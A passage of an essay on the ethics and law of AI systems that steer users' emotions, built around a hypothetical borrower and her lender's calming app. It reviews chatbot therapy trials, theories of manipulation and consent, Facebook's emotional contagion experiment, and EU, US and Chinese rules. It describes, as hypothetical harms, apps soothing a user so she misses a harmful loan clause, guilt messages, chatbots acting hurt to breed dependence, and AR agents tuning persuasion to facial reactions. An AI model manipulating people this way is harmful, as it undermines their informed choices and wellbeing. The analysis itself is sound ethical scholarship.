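More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse, so Kai may have done more to protect students against a general worsening than to relieve their existing anxiety. Its advantage over group therapy is also less impressive because the therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. Kai's advantage over both groups persisted three months later among the 64% of students who still responded.

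Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the others. Shoshani and colleagues found that this heavier use accounted for the link between loneliness and greater relief from anxiety. This finding could also be concerning, and they acknowledge that relying on AI might discourage people from building human relationships.

Other studies are less encouraging, especially about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined earlier trials and found a modest benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations, from ten studies) but almost none for anxiety (0.03, from eight). In the main analysis of *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither an AI nor trained peers reduced young adults' anxiety significantly more than no intervention. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence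 Conversational Agent*, some patients waiting for talking therapy in London received the chatbot Wysa. Their depression scores changed by about as much as those of patients without it, although the trial randomised only 76 people and lost track of 30.

The evidence that chatbots help is therefore stronger for depression than for anxiety like Mara's. It also covers short periods. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviewed student trials in which the interventions lasted from about seven days to 16 weeks, so we can learn little from them about the effects of years of use.

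### What a lower score leaves out

The anxiety questionnaire that Shoshani and colleagues used measures how often people have had symptoms over the past two weeks, not whether their worries were fitting or what they did about the cause. A trial would record the same improvement whether Mara lowered her score by understanding the contract, turning down the loan, or listening to music until she stopped thinking about it.

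A drop in symptoms is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot respected people's autonomy, which depends on what they understood, what they chose and whether they could refuse. Participants in these trials volunteered, and ethics rules required the researchers to get their informed consent. A company could deploy the same chatbot without those protections and get similar symptom scores.

Relief can still support autonomy, because severe depression can leave someone unable to carry out plans they care about, and treatment may restore that ability. Researchers could look for this directly by asking whether people acted on more of their own plans, whether they understood what the chatbot had been doing, and how they coped after it was gone. The Therabot trial tested a little of this by removing the prompts for the last four weeks, but users could still talk to the chatbot whenever they liked.

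A lower distress score may even mean that a patient has lost a useful emotion. Liu and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of technologies that intervene in emotions in care settings, and found that they mainly aimed to reduce negative emotions and increase positive ones. They criticise systems that tell sad people to cheer up or offer breathing exercises to get rid of anger. Frustration may push a patient to demand better care, and sadness may help someone grieve. The review doesn't show how often treatment removes a useful emotion, but it gives a good reason not to count every fall in distress as a benefit.

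Liu and colleagues propose "emotion support" as an alternative to emotion regulation. One of their examples is an online community where people with dementia can share "real and raw" feelings without judgment. For Mara, support might mean telling her it makes sense to be nervous before taking out a big loan, and asking which clause worries her. She might be just as anxious afterwards, but she would know what to ask the lender in the morning.

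## The view that consent makes steering permissible

Mara may not want that sort of support. Perhaps she has read the terms, knows which clause to ask about in the morning, and just wants slow music to help her sleep. If she switched the app on for that purpose, it is hard to see why anyone else should object.

People often use outside help to change their feelings. They watch sad films when they want to cry, drink coffee before a dull meeting, and call friends who make them laugh. Coffee changes how people feel without giving them a reason to feel differently, yet hardly anyone thinks coffee drinkers have given up their autonomy. Choosing how to feel and picking a tool for it seems an ordinary part of running one's own life. If Mara may look for a song that calms her, she may presumably let a machine find one for her.

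Consent also removes a duty, rather than just adding a reason in favour of an act. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to get to the airport. When the owner agrees, the borrower no longer has a duty to leave the car alone. Taking it might still be wrong for another reason, such as the trip being trivial when the owner badly needs the car. Likewise, Mara's permission would cancel her complaint about the steering rather than outweigh it, even if the music turned out to be a bad idea.

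### What wrong does consent remove?

The defence from consent is simplest if manipulation is never wrong in itself. Gibert (2023) defends such a "Reductive View" in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Gibert rejects the view of most philosophers, who trace the wrong to what manipulation does to a person's reasoning.

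Gibert's argument relies on cases where someone makes another person reason worse without seeming to wrong them. Parmer's (2024) reply to Gibert, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot.

If Gibert is right, consent can remove the wrong wherever the person can waive the right in question. A punch is normally an assault, but a boxer can't call an opponent's punch in the ring an assault. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) defends a right that might be the one that matters for Mara. Douglas presents a series of interventions that seem wrong and argues that five explanations other than such a right leave some of the wrongness unexplained. People waive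 their right against bodily interference whenever they let a dentist drill a tooth, so they could plausibly waive a right over their minds too. Mara can't waive anyone else's rights, though. If the app cheers her up so that she will talk her sister into co-signing the loan, her sister can still complain.

The main objection to Gibert is that some wrongful manipulation doesn't seem to infringe any independent right. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert replies that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. Parmer also thinks Gibert must explain why people so often complain of manipulation if manipulation itself is never the problem.

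The guilt message raises the same difficulty. Suppose people really did go to a lot of trouble over Mara's loan, so the message doesn't mislead her. Douglas's right might cover it, but a right broad enough to forbid true remarks that play on someone's conscience starts to look the same as a right against manipulation.

This is a problem for Gibert, but not much of one for the defender of consent, because people could waive a right against manipulation too. Parmer suggests that in the basketball case, the conventions of competition can make taunting permissible, although manipulation is wrong by default. This even helps the defender, because it is close to saying that players accept taunting when they step onto the court.

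Marcia Baron's view is harder to reconcile with the claim that consent makes steering permissible. She treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence others too much or in the wrong ways, and a person's consent doesn't obviously remove that vice in whoever is influencing them. But playing someone the music they asked for hardly shows this vice, and the more serious disputes are about what counts as asking.

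### What valid consent requires of a steering system

The first condition is disclosure. The makers would have to tell Mara that the app estimates her feelings, what it measures, which state it aims for, who chose that state, and roughly how often the estimate is wrong. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. Slow music probably passes, since people play it to themselves. The guilt message would be less likely to work if a notice above it read "we are about to make you feel guilty so that you stop worrying".

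Mara's expectations also matter. Breakey is mainly concerned with people who argue sincerely but leave out true facts that might change the listener's mind. Such omissions are much less troubling when the listener has good reason to expect them, as with a salesperson. Mara should expect a lender to talk up its loan, but she has no reason to expect a calming app to do so.

She also has to understand what the makers disclose. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires fairly little understanding, which seems right, since patients can agree to an anaesthetic without knowing any pharmacology. Mara needn't know how the app processes her pulse, but she does need to know that it is trying to change how she feels about whatever is on her mind, including the loan. Wording can also interfere with consent. *Consent's Been Framed* argues that if ignorance can spoil a patient's consent, so can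 framing effects, and that the solution is to eliminate those effects. An app could try to do this by telling Mara both that it will help her relax and that it will make her worry less, even about things that deserve worry.

Consent must be voluntary. Dougherty (2019) imagines a hairdresser who threatens a customer with scissors until they agree to an avant-garde haircut. The agreement doesn't release the hairdresser from the duty not to cut the customer's hair that way. A lender who charged Mara extra for refusing the app would also be penalizing her refusal, though more mildly. A discount for accepting might also penalize refusal, depending on what she would have paid if the app didn't exist. The threat can also come from a third party. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew says that a surgeon does wrong by operating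 if they know that the patient's family threatened to cut the patient off for refusing surgery. So a developer who knows that an employer forces its staff to install a wellness app can't rely on the fact that they tapped "agree".

Most anxious people are competent to make decisions, but someone in a severe panic may not be. A system that estimates emotion can provide some evidence of this if its estimates are reasonably accurate. Its designers could have it wait to ask for consent until the person is calmer, though a sales team might prefer that it ask when the person is least able to decide.

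Finally, Mara must be able to withdraw. A stop button is easy to build, but she will stay calm for a while after the music stops, and her stored data will remain even after the calm fades. Being calm may also remove her motive for pressing the button. A time limit is therefore useful, because it ends the steering even if she never feels like ending it.

### Goal, means, data and adjustments

A person can meet all these conditions and still have agreed to less than the system does. Mara might share the app's goal of calm but reject one of its means, such as guilt. She might accept the means but not the goal, because she likes slow music while she reads contracts but wants to stay as wary as she is. Or she might accept both but limit the data, letting the app use the buttons she presses but not her pulse.

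Even if she agrees to all three, she may object to a particular adjustment. Suppose she is reading the clause about the second year when her pulse jumps, and the app responds with a slower song. She asked for calm, slow music and pulse tracking, but she may never have imagined that the app would soothe her just as she found the problem.

Closed loops make this kind of surprise likely, because the system chooses each adjustment after the person has consented. She can't approve each one in advance, and an app that needed her approval before every change of tempo would be useless for getting to sleep. But she can set limits, such as the methods it may use, the hours it may run, and a rule that it must stay silent while she is reading anything she might sign.

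### Standing consent and Ulysses contracts

Permission of this kind is standing consent, which is given once and covers a series of later acts until the person withdraws it. For example, a neighbour who is given a spare key to water the plants during a holiday may come in every day without ringing first, but may not read the post and has to stop coming in when told to.

In a Ulysses contract, a person goes further and tells others in advance to ignore a later "stop". In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements, asking doctors in advance to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who uses a manipulative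 tactic to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner. The tactic would be much easier to justify if the woman had asked for it beforehand.

Suppose Mara panics before every big decision and lost a good flat last year because of it. On Sunday she tells the app to calm her on Thursday night and to keep going until morning even if she asks it to stop. On Thursday night she asks it to stop.

On Sunday, Mara was calm and well informed, and she predicted exactly this. But on Thursday she may have just discovered that the rate triples. Ulysses knew in advance that his wish to be untied would come from the song, so he could discount it. Mara's wish might come from her old panic or from the contract, and an app that measures only her pulse can't tell which. Unless it can find out, it should let her go. It would be easier to defend the reverse agreement, in which she tells the app on Sunday not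 to soothe her until she has finished reading, even if she begs for music.

### When the system that asks also sets the mood

Manipulated consent is usually thought invalid for much the same reason as coerced consent. Consent matters because it lets people decide what others may do to them. If the person seeking permission manipulates that decision, the permission mostly reflects the manipulator's wishes.

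This problem can arise even when nobody lies to the user. Suppose Mara's app plays soothing music for a few minutes during setup and then asks whether it may adjust her mood. She feels calm, takes this as a sign that the app is harmless, and agrees. Her agreement is valid only if the music didn't manipulate her. A defender of consent would like to settle that by asking whether she had agreed to the music, but nobody had asked her yet. If the company cites her agreement from last week, the same question arises about that agreement.

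The only way to avoid this circularity is to get a first consent that the steering didn't shape. The company could ask before the loop starts, with the music off, or the request could come from outside the loop, such as from the phone's own settings. It is enough that the company doesn't influence Mara's mood while she decides. Her mood doesn't have to be perfectly neutral, since nobody's ever is. Renewals are harder because months of steering may have changed the person renewing.

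Pettigrew argues that the way someone's preferences formed can also weaken their consent. In one example, a family punished a child for ever wanting anything, and as an adult that person sincerely prefers that others have what they want. If this person offers a visitor an ornament, Pettigrew thinks it is somewhat wrong for the visitor to take it, though less wrong than taking it without the offer. In another example, Holt never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Raising the child makes Holt see the work differently and come to value it, and Pettigrew thinks Holt's later consent to a second child is fully effective. The pressure led Holt to pay long attention to what raising a child involves, which left Holt more room to make up their own mind than the punished child, who had very little.

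The contrast carries over fairly well to software, though Pettigrew isn't writing about it and a phone app is a much weaker force than a bullying family. A user who comes to like an app by noticing how she feels after using it resembles Holt. If she has learned that switching it off makes it send a message that sounds hurt, her preference for leaving it on has a worse history, so her consent counts for less.

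### Would an autonomous person agree anyway?

Sarah Buss's argument might excuse some steering that nobody explicitly agreed to. She thinks the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person, and depend on that person to make it. Mara, for example, still decides whether to sign after the guilt message. Her second reason is that an autonomous person would accept some manipulation in courtship.

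The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to each. False beliefs and pressure can leave someone's values and ability to reason intact but still make them worse at getting what they want, which can plausibly be called a loss of autonomy. If Mara wants low payments and the app has led her to think hers are fixed, her choice defeats her own purpose. Defenders of autonomy can reply to the courtship example that manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't wrongful.

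Buss seems right that a life without any manipulation would be a poor one. But the fact that a reasonable person would accept some manipulation doesn't show that Mara has accepted this app's. Breakey allows people to influence others in ways those others have agreed to or would be expected to agree to. Relying on expected agreement makes sense when asking is impossible or would spoil the interaction, as it would if a lover asked permission before each compliment. Slow music still works well if the app asks first, so the app doesn't have that reason to guess whether Mara would agree.

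### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' News Feeds (the streams of friends' posts). The researchers, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one at Facebook and two at Cornell University, wanted to know whether emotions spread through a social network without direct contact. They treated Facebook's terms of use as consent.

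The researchers ran two experiments at the same time. In one, Facebook hid some posts containing at least one positive word from users' feeds, and in the other, some containing at least one negative word. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

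When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. People who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the 0.1-point drop amounted to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for the therapy chatbot that Kuta and colleagues tested. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that small effects add up on such a large network, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day by early 2013.

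The Facebook study is weaker evidence about what users felt than about what they wrote. Someone whose feed has turned gloomy may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact, without feeling any worse. The study also wasn't emotional steering, because Facebook didn't set a target for each user's feelings or keep adjusting the feed to reach one.

Users' consent to the experiment was weak. Kramer and colleagues wrote that their work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users' agreement to the policy amounted to informed consent. They said this just after explaining that software had counted the words in posts, so no researcher read them. At best, users had agreed to the use of their data. Facebook hadn't told them that it might hide their friends' good news to see whether they became gloomier, so they couldn't opt out. The version of the policy in force that week didn't contain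 the word "research", which Facebook added a few months later.

Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints in the outcry over Facebook's experiment: participants had given no consent beyond the terms of service, and there was no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. Verma stood by the decision to publish, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might have collected the data without fully respecting informed consent and the chance to opt out.

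Some bioethicists defended the study. According to Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study*, Michelle Meyer and 32 others warned that the criticism would drive social trials underground. BioEdge reports that they also argued in *Nature* that the study was no different from Facebook's usual practice. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) describes a related argument she made with Christopher Chabris about the "A/B illusion", the tendency to be more suspicious of a company that compares two untested practices than of one that imposes either of them on everybody.

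Meyer has a good point about harm. Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, and a company that never studies the effects of such decisions isn't treating its users any better. But the defence does little to show that users consented. If they hadn't agreed to the experiment, and it was like everything else Facebook did to their feeds, they may not have agreed to the rest either.

Later writing suggests that many users still want to know about such experiments. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* responds to a 2024 article in which Tim Weiss called for transparency, informed consent and accountability in platform experiments. Straub found that nearly 40% of users cared most about transparency, a larger share than for any other factor, including the purpose of the research and its effects on people. But Straub doubts that an ethical framework like Weiss's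 would be enough on its own.

Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) observe in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?* that, in medicine, the requirement of valid consent is discussed much less for psychological interventions than for bodily ones. A clinic that wanted to give Mara a sedative before she signed would have to explain it and get her agreement first. If an app's music calmed her just as much, it is hard to see why a sentence in its terms of service should be enough.

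## The view that emotional life needs protection in law

A company could explain its app to Mara in full and wait for her answer, instead of relying on a sentence in its terms of service. Some lawyers and philosophers think even this wouldn't protect her enough.

Mara decides alone, the night before a deadline, while the company can test thousands of ways of asking her to agree. She can judge tonight's music but not what two years of it will do to her. If nearly every borrower accepts the app, lenders may start to wonder about those who refuse. The app will also affect people who never agreed to it, such as a partner she stops confiding in. Factory safety law follows similar reasoning. Workers can't sign away the guard on a machine, because if some could, employers would soon expect all of them to do it.

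### Mental integrity

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in *Crimes against Minds* (2014) that the law protects bodies far more thoroughly than minds. A stranger who slaps Mara commits an offence, but someone who quietly makes her miserable for a month may not, even though the misery does her more harm than the slap. Bublitz and Merkel proposed a human right to mental self-determination, with criminal penalties for severe interference.

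In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) define the closely related idea of mental integrity as a person's control over their own mental states and brain data, so that nobody may monitor or manipulate these without consent. A right to mental integrity would help Mara against a company that relied on vague terms. But she would give up the protection whenever she validly agreed, because the definition only rules out acts done without consent. The right makes consent more important, but doesn't show that consent is insufficient. The same is true of Douglas's right against mental interference if people can waive it.

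Freedom of thought might offer stronger protection, because international human rights law treats it as absolute, so no government may override it for the sake of other benefits. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a study of British attitudes, cites the lawyer Susie Alegre's suggestion that "thought" could include emotional states. It would be hard to extend the right to every influence on feelings, because an absolute right is workable only if it covers very few acts, and even the music in a supermarket changes emotional states.

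In the book *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar best known for defending nudges, proposed a right not to be manipulated. Sunstein would begin with the worst cases, such as companies that trick people out of their money. In earlier work, Sunstein called an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation.

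Sunstein's right mainly protects choices, whereas the right to mental integrity protects the state of mind itself. Suppose the app secretly cheers Mara up during a week when she has nothing to decide. She could complain that the app violated her mental integrity, but she would struggle to name a choice it manipulated.

### Devices that read and stimulate emotion

Steinert and Friedrich write about affective brain–computer interfaces, which use brain signals to detect emotions and sometimes to change them. They distinguish between monitoring a feeling, influencing it from outside, and stimulating the brain directly. MindMelody does the first two. The third requires surgeons to implant electrodes. Stimulating the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, can produce fear or happiness, and engineers have proposed a closed-loop "emotional prosthesis" that would produce such effects automatically.

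Steinert and Friedrich worry even about monitoring emotions. One company has designed headphones that pick music to suit the wearer's mood, and a camera that takes a picture whenever the wearer is emotionally engaged. The wearer no longer has to notice the feeling or consider whether to act on it, and Steinert and Friedrich regard doing so as a crucial part of being a moral agent. This worry seems overstated for headphones, since letting a machine choose the next song doesn't make anyone a worse person. It is more convincing for a device that removes someone's anger before they have worked out what caused it.

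An apartment might dim its lights when its owner gets angry. If she calms down, it is unclear how much of the calming she did herself, and so how responsible she is for her temper. Armies might want to reduce soldiers' fear, empathy or remorse. A soldier could agree to this, but nearby civilians would bear much of the risk, and the soldier can't consent for them.

Direct stimulation could also leave people unsure where a feeling came from. Many people are afraid of flying although they believe it is safe, and they find the mismatch confusing. Wondering whether an implant had caused the fear could be much more disturbing. In interviews, some participants in trials of deep brain stimulation said they worried that it could produce inauthentic emotions.

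Steinert and Friedrich conclude that direct stimulation is generally more problematic than outside influence, partly because its effects may be irreversible. They worry least about clinics and research, where strict rules apply, and more about consumer products. The setting probably matters more than the technique. A patient who adjusts an implant with a psychiatrist may have more control over her feelings than Mara has over her lender's free app.

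### Affective self-alienation

*Affective AI Safety* describes a slower kind of harm, which it calls affective self-alienation. A system comes to shape a person's emotional responses more than her own history of caring about things does. Her feelings still seem natural to her. But because feelings direct attention, she also starts to notice different things, and may no longer be able to see what she has lost.

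Suppose Mara's app soothes her every time she opens a bill. After two years, interest rates no longer make her uneasy, so she stops looking at them. If the company asks whether she wants to continue, she sincerely says yes. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have learned to want only what their circumstances allow. Mara's case is similar, except that the app has changed her feelings directly, without taking any options away.

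This is the best argument against relying on consent, because the harm may remove the feeling that would have led her to object. But it needs a better account of which feelings are a person's own. Mara's old unease about money may have come from a father who shouted about bills. As with Klenk and Hancock's point about autonomy, her history can't be free of outside influence, but it might count as her own if she could notice the influences and resist them.

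The idea is also hard to test. If feeling content can be a symptom of self-alienation, Mara's contentment can't show that she is fine. Researchers would have to compare what she cares about now with what she said she cared about before, or see how she feels after some months without the app. The paper accepts that people's reports at the time aren't enough, and calls for measures of lost autonomy that don't yet exist. Without them, a court could hardly decide whether an app had alienated Mara from her feelings or helped her get over her father.

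The paper also describes harms that don't depend on this idea. If an emotion detector tends to read women as sad and men as angry, it reinforces a stereotype about all women and men, including those who have never used the detector. A chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel can harm the other person. A user's consent doesn't cover either harm, so these are clearer reasons for regulation.

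### Is the closed loop itself the danger?

Rosenberg (2026) argues in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that the law should target the closed loop. A sponsor, such as a carmaker, might set the loop's objective.

In Rosenberg's example, someone wearing AI glasses sits in a café, thinking about buying a car. The glasses add a realistic virtual couple at the next table, who chat and eventually mention how happy they are with their new car. The couple talk more about performance when the wearer seems more attentive at the mention of the engine, and drop the sound system when it gets no reaction. The wearer thinks he is overhearing strangers and doesn't know that the conversation is being adjusted to his facial expressions.

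Rosenberg argues that a good salesperson and a customer can watch each other's faces, whereas an AI agent watches the customer with a made-up face that reveals nothing. The company behind the agent can also remember which tactics worked on a person and reuse them later through a new character, whom the person may take for a stranger.

Rosenberg would ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact. A practical advantage of this ban is that an inspector could check whether Mara's pulse affects which message she gets next without first defining manipulation or determining what the company intended.

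But the loop seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the wrong. The guilt message would be manipulative even if the app sent everybody the same one. A patient might welcome a chatbot that watched her reactions and kept adjusting its arguments until she agreed to take her heart medicine. The ban would also need careful wording to cover Mara's lender, which could say that its loop optimises calm and doesn't persuade anyone. Rosenberg relies on imagined scenarios rather than experiments, so it is unclear how much more persuasive the loop makes these systems.

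### Could these rights forbid welcome help?

These proposals might restrict uses of the technology that many people would want. Steinert and Friedrich mention that brain interfaces could help people with severe paralysis express their emotions, and that an emotional prosthesis could ease traumatic memories. A system might also learn that a patient is more willing to take medicine in a certain mood and remind him then. If nobody could waive the right to mental integrity, all of these uses would be illegal.

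But if everybody can waive the right, the worries about deadlines, social pressure and slow change apply again. A sensible compromise is a right that people can normally waive, plus a few bans that they can't. The bans make most sense where refusing is difficult, as it is for employees and schoolchildren, or where the operator profits from a decision that the feeling affects. Mara would lose very little from a ban on lenders' calming apps, because she could get slow music from almost anyone else.

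Lawmakers would still have to say what the bans protect. If Gibert is correct that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, a general ban on manipulation would leave that right unspecified. Mental integrity is a plausible candidate.

### What British adults think

Researchers from four UK universities studied public attitudes to these technologies in two stages and published the results in *On manipulation by emotional AI*. In 2021 they held ten online focus groups with 46 people, including groups for older people, younger people, disabled people and ethnic minorities. A moderator led each group through a story in which machines read people's emotions in everyday places, such as a bus station and a hire car. For most of the technologies, participants saw both a good and a bad outcome.

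The moderators didn't ask specifically about manipulation, but participants in every kind of group raised it, mainly when discussing social media and a toy dinosaur that responds to a child's voice and face. One participant said of emotion, "We own it." Some thought the toy would exploit anxious parents by hinting that their child was falling behind. Others described relatives who had come to believe or share things on social media against their own interests. The researchers conclude that people fear two kinds of manipulation, one that covertly exploits a weakness and another that damages the ability to think rationally.

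In the summer of 2022, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. They described a toy that interprets the emotion in a child's voice and adapts its play or tries to cheer the child up, which is close to emotional steering. 38% were comfortable with the toy, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% were unsure. Many more were worried about where the emotional data would go (68%) and what the toy might say or advise (63%). The researchers also asked about fake videos and automated accounts that give political messages more emotional power. Only 19% were comfortable with these and 59% were not.

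The wording may have affected the answers. Two of the three statements about the toy began "I would have concerns", and to agree with the favourable one, people also had to agree that they wished they had owned such toys. The political question was more about deception than reading emotions. The survey is therefore good evidence that people worry about companies exploiting emotional data, especially children's, but it doesn't show that most people object to a machine trying to cheer someone up. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

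The researchers want regulators to put precaution ahead of innovation where systems covertly exploit people's weaknesses. They acknowledge that evidence that such systems actually manipulate people is lacking or unclear.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned some practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
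- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the lender's app soothes Mara so that she won't notice the clause that triples the rate, and she signs a loan that ruins her. This plausibly meets every condition of the ban, since the harm can be financial. If she can easily afford the loan, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply, however the app got her signature.

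The Act combines several of the philosophers' views. Its ban applies only to manipulative techniques, but an explanatory recital says these can include techniques that people notice and still can't control or resist. So an open guilt trip could count, though it wouldn't on the hidden-influence view. The words "aim or effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion. The ban also requires significant harm, so a manipulative system can be legal if its result is good.

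Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, whether the ban applies depends heavily on harm. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, because significant harm is unlikely. Susser and colleagues would say that even this chatbot damages the way its users decide. The guidelines give another example close to Mara's music, in which background audio or images alter people's moods and so influence their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. On their reading, the ban can also cover a system that has learned manipulative techniques by itself during training.

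Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies even without a manipulative technique, but only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Mara's anxiety before a deadline probably isn't such a vulnerability, though extreme poverty would be.

Article 5(1)(f), by contrast, doesn't require manipulation or harm. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the way someone types but not the meaning of the words. The warehouse app that calms angry staff would therefore be illegal if it inferred their anger from their pulse or typing rhythm, even if every worker had agreed to it. Checking for burnout wouldn't qualify for the medical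 exception, because the guidelines exclude general monitoring of that kind.

The article contains no exception for consent. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have no general one either, but the recital says they shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, that follows medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. The Act therefore treats therapy as a special case, for much the same reasons that distinguish a therapist from a lender. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* describes as finalised, so companies should check the current wording of these provisions.

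### When a changed mood distorts no decision

If an app lifts a man's grief for a week and he makes no decisions in that time, Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply, because it requires a decision he would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention a decision, but it still requires distorted behaviour. The third ban is limited to work and education, so if he uses the app elsewhere, none of the three applies.

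The gap is a little narrower than this suggests, because many changes of mood eventually affect a decision. A lonely person might decide to cancel dinner to keep talking to a chatbot, for example. But someone would still have to show that the chatbot caused that decision and that significant harm was likely. Affective self-alienation is especially hard to cover, since it may consist of hundreds of small changes, none of which leads to a harmful choice by itself.

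The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adult consumers more broadly. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on it yet. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Mara wouldn't have to show significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

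The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters think of manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour. If so, an app that only changed Mara's mood would probably fall outside this ban too. The Commission's own impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the proposal would leave users to choose whether to switch off some addictive features, such as endless scrolling.

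### Rules on chatbots and dependence

The EU KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission on 17 September 2026 but not yet law, would close part of the gap for minors. Article 14 would forbid companion chatbots and general chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Nobody would have to show that the child made a bad decision. Of the EU's proposals, this one comes closest to the view that emotional life itself needs protection.

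Providers would have to assess the risk before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring it afterwards. By default, a chatbot couldn't use what it had learned about a child in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Memory can make a chatbot seem like a friend, but the chatbot may also need it to respond safely to a child who talked about suicide the night before.

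It is less clear where dependence begins. It may be fine for a child to confide in a chatbot and feel better, but it is more worrying if the chatbot acts hurt when the child leaves. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover the training that makes chatbots so agreeable. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Her statement goes further than the proposal, which restricts designs that create dependence but not companionship itself.

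Parents' consent may not be a good substitute for these rules. In 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for companion chatbots, with access from 13 if parents agree, according to its press release *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. But parents may not know what they are agreeing to. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

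New York and California also give minors more protection than adults. New York's S9051B, signed in October 2026, restricts twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors. The state's earlier law on companion chatbots still covers adults, and requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human and a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is similar. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator has to say that it is artificial. The operator also needs a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and has to remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Users harmed because an operator broke the law can sue. For adults, though, the main safeguard is being told that the chatbot is a machine. The operator doesn't have to disclose any goal it has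 for the user's feelings or get permission to pursue it. The law might not cover Mara's app, since a program that plays music and sends occasional messages is hardly a companion.

China's rules go further for adults. Its 2026 interim measures on human-like AI services prohibit several practices outright, and *Affective AI Safety* calls them the only framework for such services that does so. The measures also require providers to set "emotional boundaries" and to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social life. A December 2025 draft named "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship.

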